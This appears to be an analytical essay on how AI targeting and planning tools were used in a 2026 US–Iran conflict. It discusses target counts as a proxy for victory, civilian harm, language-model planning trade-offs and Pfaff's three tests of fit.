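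On 22 July President Trump threatened to destroy a bridge or a power plant each time Iran shot at a ship, according to WTOP News' *Trump says US will destroy a bridge or power plant* (2026). The US air force could be fairly sure of destroying a bridge, but Iran's leaders would decide whether that loss was reason enough to stop attacking tankers.

Trump halted the strikes two days later. Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026) relays an Axios report that Cooper thought the bombing had weakened Iran's ability to attack ships but had used up most of the targets. Anadolu Ajansı's fuller account, *CENTCOM Komutanı Cooper'ın, "hedefler tükendiği" için Hürmüz saldırılarının bitmesini istediği iddiası* (2026), adds that Cooper said more strikes, short of full-scale war, would serve no strategic purpose. A shortage of interceptor missiles and talks led by Oman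 also influenced the decision.

The strait was still dangerous in December. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported on 4 December that more tankers had come under attack and that Iran's top security official said its seven conditions for reopening the strait were non-negotiable. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) lists an end to sanctions and to the American naval blockade among Iran's demands. The US military said it had guided more than 4,000 commercial vessels out of the Gulf in recent months. Escorts can keep oil moving whatever Iran's leaders decide, so their success is not evidence that the bombing changed the leaders' minds.

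### How much of this was due to AI

It is hard to say how much of the physical damage was due to AI, because nobody can rerun the campaign with slower targeting. It is also hard to blame AI for the deadlock, because politicians chose the aims and the terms. The tasks Brennan describes, such as ranking targets and passing on threat warnings, do not require predicting what Iran's leaders will do.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that militaries use these AI systems mainly to generate as many potentially valuable targets as possible, and that the systems don't address whether more strikes bring victory. In his view, leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

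If that is right, the number of targets became a proxy objective. The campaign would look more like the counting of damaged sites that Deptula wanted to replace than like EBO. EBO required planners to predict more than they could, but counting targets lets them skip prediction altogether. This comparison is an inference, and the American officers who planned the campaign may have privately thought hard about Iran's likely responses.

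Gallitelli describes an earlier case of the same problem. In Vietnam, American units exaggerated the number of enemy dead to please their superiors. Only 2% of American commanders later considered the body count an effective measure of success. Even an accurate count would not have helped much, because it could not measure how determined the enemy was to go on. The figures for Iran may well be accurate and still be a poor guide to who was winning.

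On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor writes that media reports have linked the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so AI's role remains unclear. If outdated intelligence was the cause, newer intelligence and a proper check could have prevented the strike, but they would not have shown how Iran's leaders would respond to losing a bridge.

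Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions that nobody challenges. AI that copies the existing process can make these errors faster, and Lewis thought the biggest risk was that nobody checks the results afterwards. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early use of AI targeting in Somalia reduced civilian harm.

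### Fluent plans and hidden priorities

In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) gives a first-hand account of planning with language models. Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, worked mostly with Claude Sonnet through Maven. The command has to keep its forces ready, manage an alliance and conduct diplomacy, often all at once. The planners asked models for a framework to organise this work.

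Each framework was tidy and plausible, but each failed in a different place, usually by putting one of the command's roles below another. Because new frameworks took little effort to produce, the planners could generate competing versions and study where they failed. They concluded that no single framework would fit and recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own missions and functions.

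Denzel worries about staffs that stop at the first plausible version of a plan. A language model can easily write a plan that gives some weight to every objective, and a reader may not notice that nobody has decided which objective matters most. Suppose a commander has 12 aircraft and three tasks that each need 6. A balanced plan gives each task 4 aircraft and fails at all three. The commander can complete two tasks by giving up the third, but has to choose which one to give up.

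Denzel says that better data and better prompts cannot fix this. That seems a little too strong, since a staff could tell the model to list what each plan sacrifices, though the commander would still have to choose. Denzel's own advice is similar: show commanders several framings and where each one fails.

Sookermany and Slensvik, who teach officers in Norway, argue in *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI favours planning that fits a template. Many Western staffs look for an enemy's *centre of gravity*, a source of strength on which the rest depends. They break the enemy down into capabilities, requirements and vulnerabilities until they find a decisive point to attack. Software handles this kind of analysis well. The German tradition, in which commanders recognise an opening as the fight develops and concentrate their forces there, is much harder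 to reduce to data.

In Sookermany and Slensvik's student exercises, teams that followed the standard procedure quickly reached similar plans, while teams that spent longer asking what kept the enemy fighting often came to very different conclusions about what the operation had to achieve. Sookermany and Slensvik give no numbers, and their observations are about templates, whether or not AI is involved. But the observations suggest how a fast template could mislead a staff. Planners who must fill in a box for the enemy's critical node will probably fill it in, even against an enemy like Hezbollah that has got rid of such nodes.

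None of this compares staffs that use AI with staffs that don't. There is some evidence from emergency response that AI helps. *Beyond Linear Planning* (Liikola and Blomvall, 2025) cites research in which teams that included AI were more efficient and had better shared awareness of the situation than all-human teams, although their members felt that they understood one another less well. However, emergency teams don't face an opponent who studies their plan and adapts to it. A test closer to war would run the same campaign for staffs with and without AI, each against a free opponent like Van Riper, and record which staff noticed sooner that the opponent had changed tactics.

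### Simulating thousands of responses

Liikola and Blomvall are much more hopeful about AI. They expect groups of AI agents to generate and assess thousands of courses of action in real time, and to follow an enemy's critical points as they move instead of fixing them at the start. This might ease an old limit on planning, since a human staff can work through only a few enemy responses. They also warn that if planners use AI mainly to reduce and simplify data, they may bring back the mechanical planning that AI was supposed to replace.

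Running more simulations does not necessarily reveal more of the ways an enemy could respond. In the invented case of Red's northern province, the battery commanders switched to spotters and field telephones after losing the operations centre. If the model sends every target report through the operations centre, that workaround will not appear even in 10,000 runs.

A larger search also makes the best score less trustworthy, just as a longer list of targets does. A staff that searches thousands of plans should therefore test the highest-scoring plan again with a different model, or against people who are trying to defeat the plan.

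Liikola and Blomvall use the example of Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, when soldiers without insignia took over the regional parliament. Ukrainian and Western officials struggled to decide what kind of event it was, and a rigged referendum followed within 19 days. Liikola and Blomvall admit that AI agents might not have prevented the operation, but think the agents could have helped defenders recognise it sooner. This is speculative, but recognising an unfamiliar event as it unfolds is easier than predicting it months in advance.

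CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports Anthropic's disclosure that an adversary linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target American naval forces. An enemy with access to the model an American staff uses could also practise against it, as the adversarial policies were trained against Go programs, though nothing suggests that Iran has done this.

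### Pfaff's three tests of fit

Pfaff's monograph for the US Army War College is about when commanders should trust an AI system's output. If the system labels an object as a tank, an officer can look at the image, and the staff can record how often the labels are right. Nobody can check a plan this way before carrying it out. Even afterwards, the result does not settle whether the plan was good, because the best available plan may fail and a bad one may succeed by luck.

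Pfaff therefore proposes judging the whole arrangement of people, data and software by how well it fits the environment in which it has to work. The monograph sets out three tests:

- *Representational fit*: whether the system makes the battlefield easier to understand.
- *Inferential fit*: whether it helps people to form plausible explanations from uncertain evidence.
- *Adaptive fit*: whether feedback improves their decisions over time.

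In Pfaff's opening example, software flags a group of armoured vehicles in a valley as unusual because they are too spread out for a defence and too irregular for an attack. Soldiers suspect the formation is a feint or is protecting something valuable, such as an air-defence battery. They look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support one explanation or the other, and the software updates its analysis as evidence comes in.

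Representational fit would require the system to record those signals and supply vehicles, and to be able to represent a formation that matches no known type. If the software had to label every formation as an attack or a defence, the soldiers would never learn that this one was odd.

Inferential fit can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose the soldiers consider three explanations, and then detect strong radar signals from the valley:

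| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of radar signals | Probability after detecting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine movement | 50% | 10% | 17% |
| Feint | 25% | 20% | 17% |
| Protecting a battery | 25% | 80% | 67% |

The signals are useful because they are much more likely under one explanation than under the others. If a system gave only the explanation it ranked highest, the soldiers would have no reason to look for these signals.

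Suppose the enemy learns what American staffs look for and puts cheap transmitters among its decoys, so that the chance of a feint producing radar signals rises from 20% to 80%. After the same detection, the correct probability that the vehicles are protecting a battery is 44%, and a feint is just as likely. The old table still gives 67% for a battery. To pass the test of adaptive fit, the staff has to find out after each strike what was in the valley and correct the table before the next one.

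Pfaff argues that advantage in war comes from adapting faster than the enemy, and that deciding faster is not enough. A quick system with slow feedback can do worse than a slower one, because it repeats its mistake more often before anyone notices. If the staff in this example struck nine such formations before the first damage assessment came back, it would expect to find six batteries but find about four.
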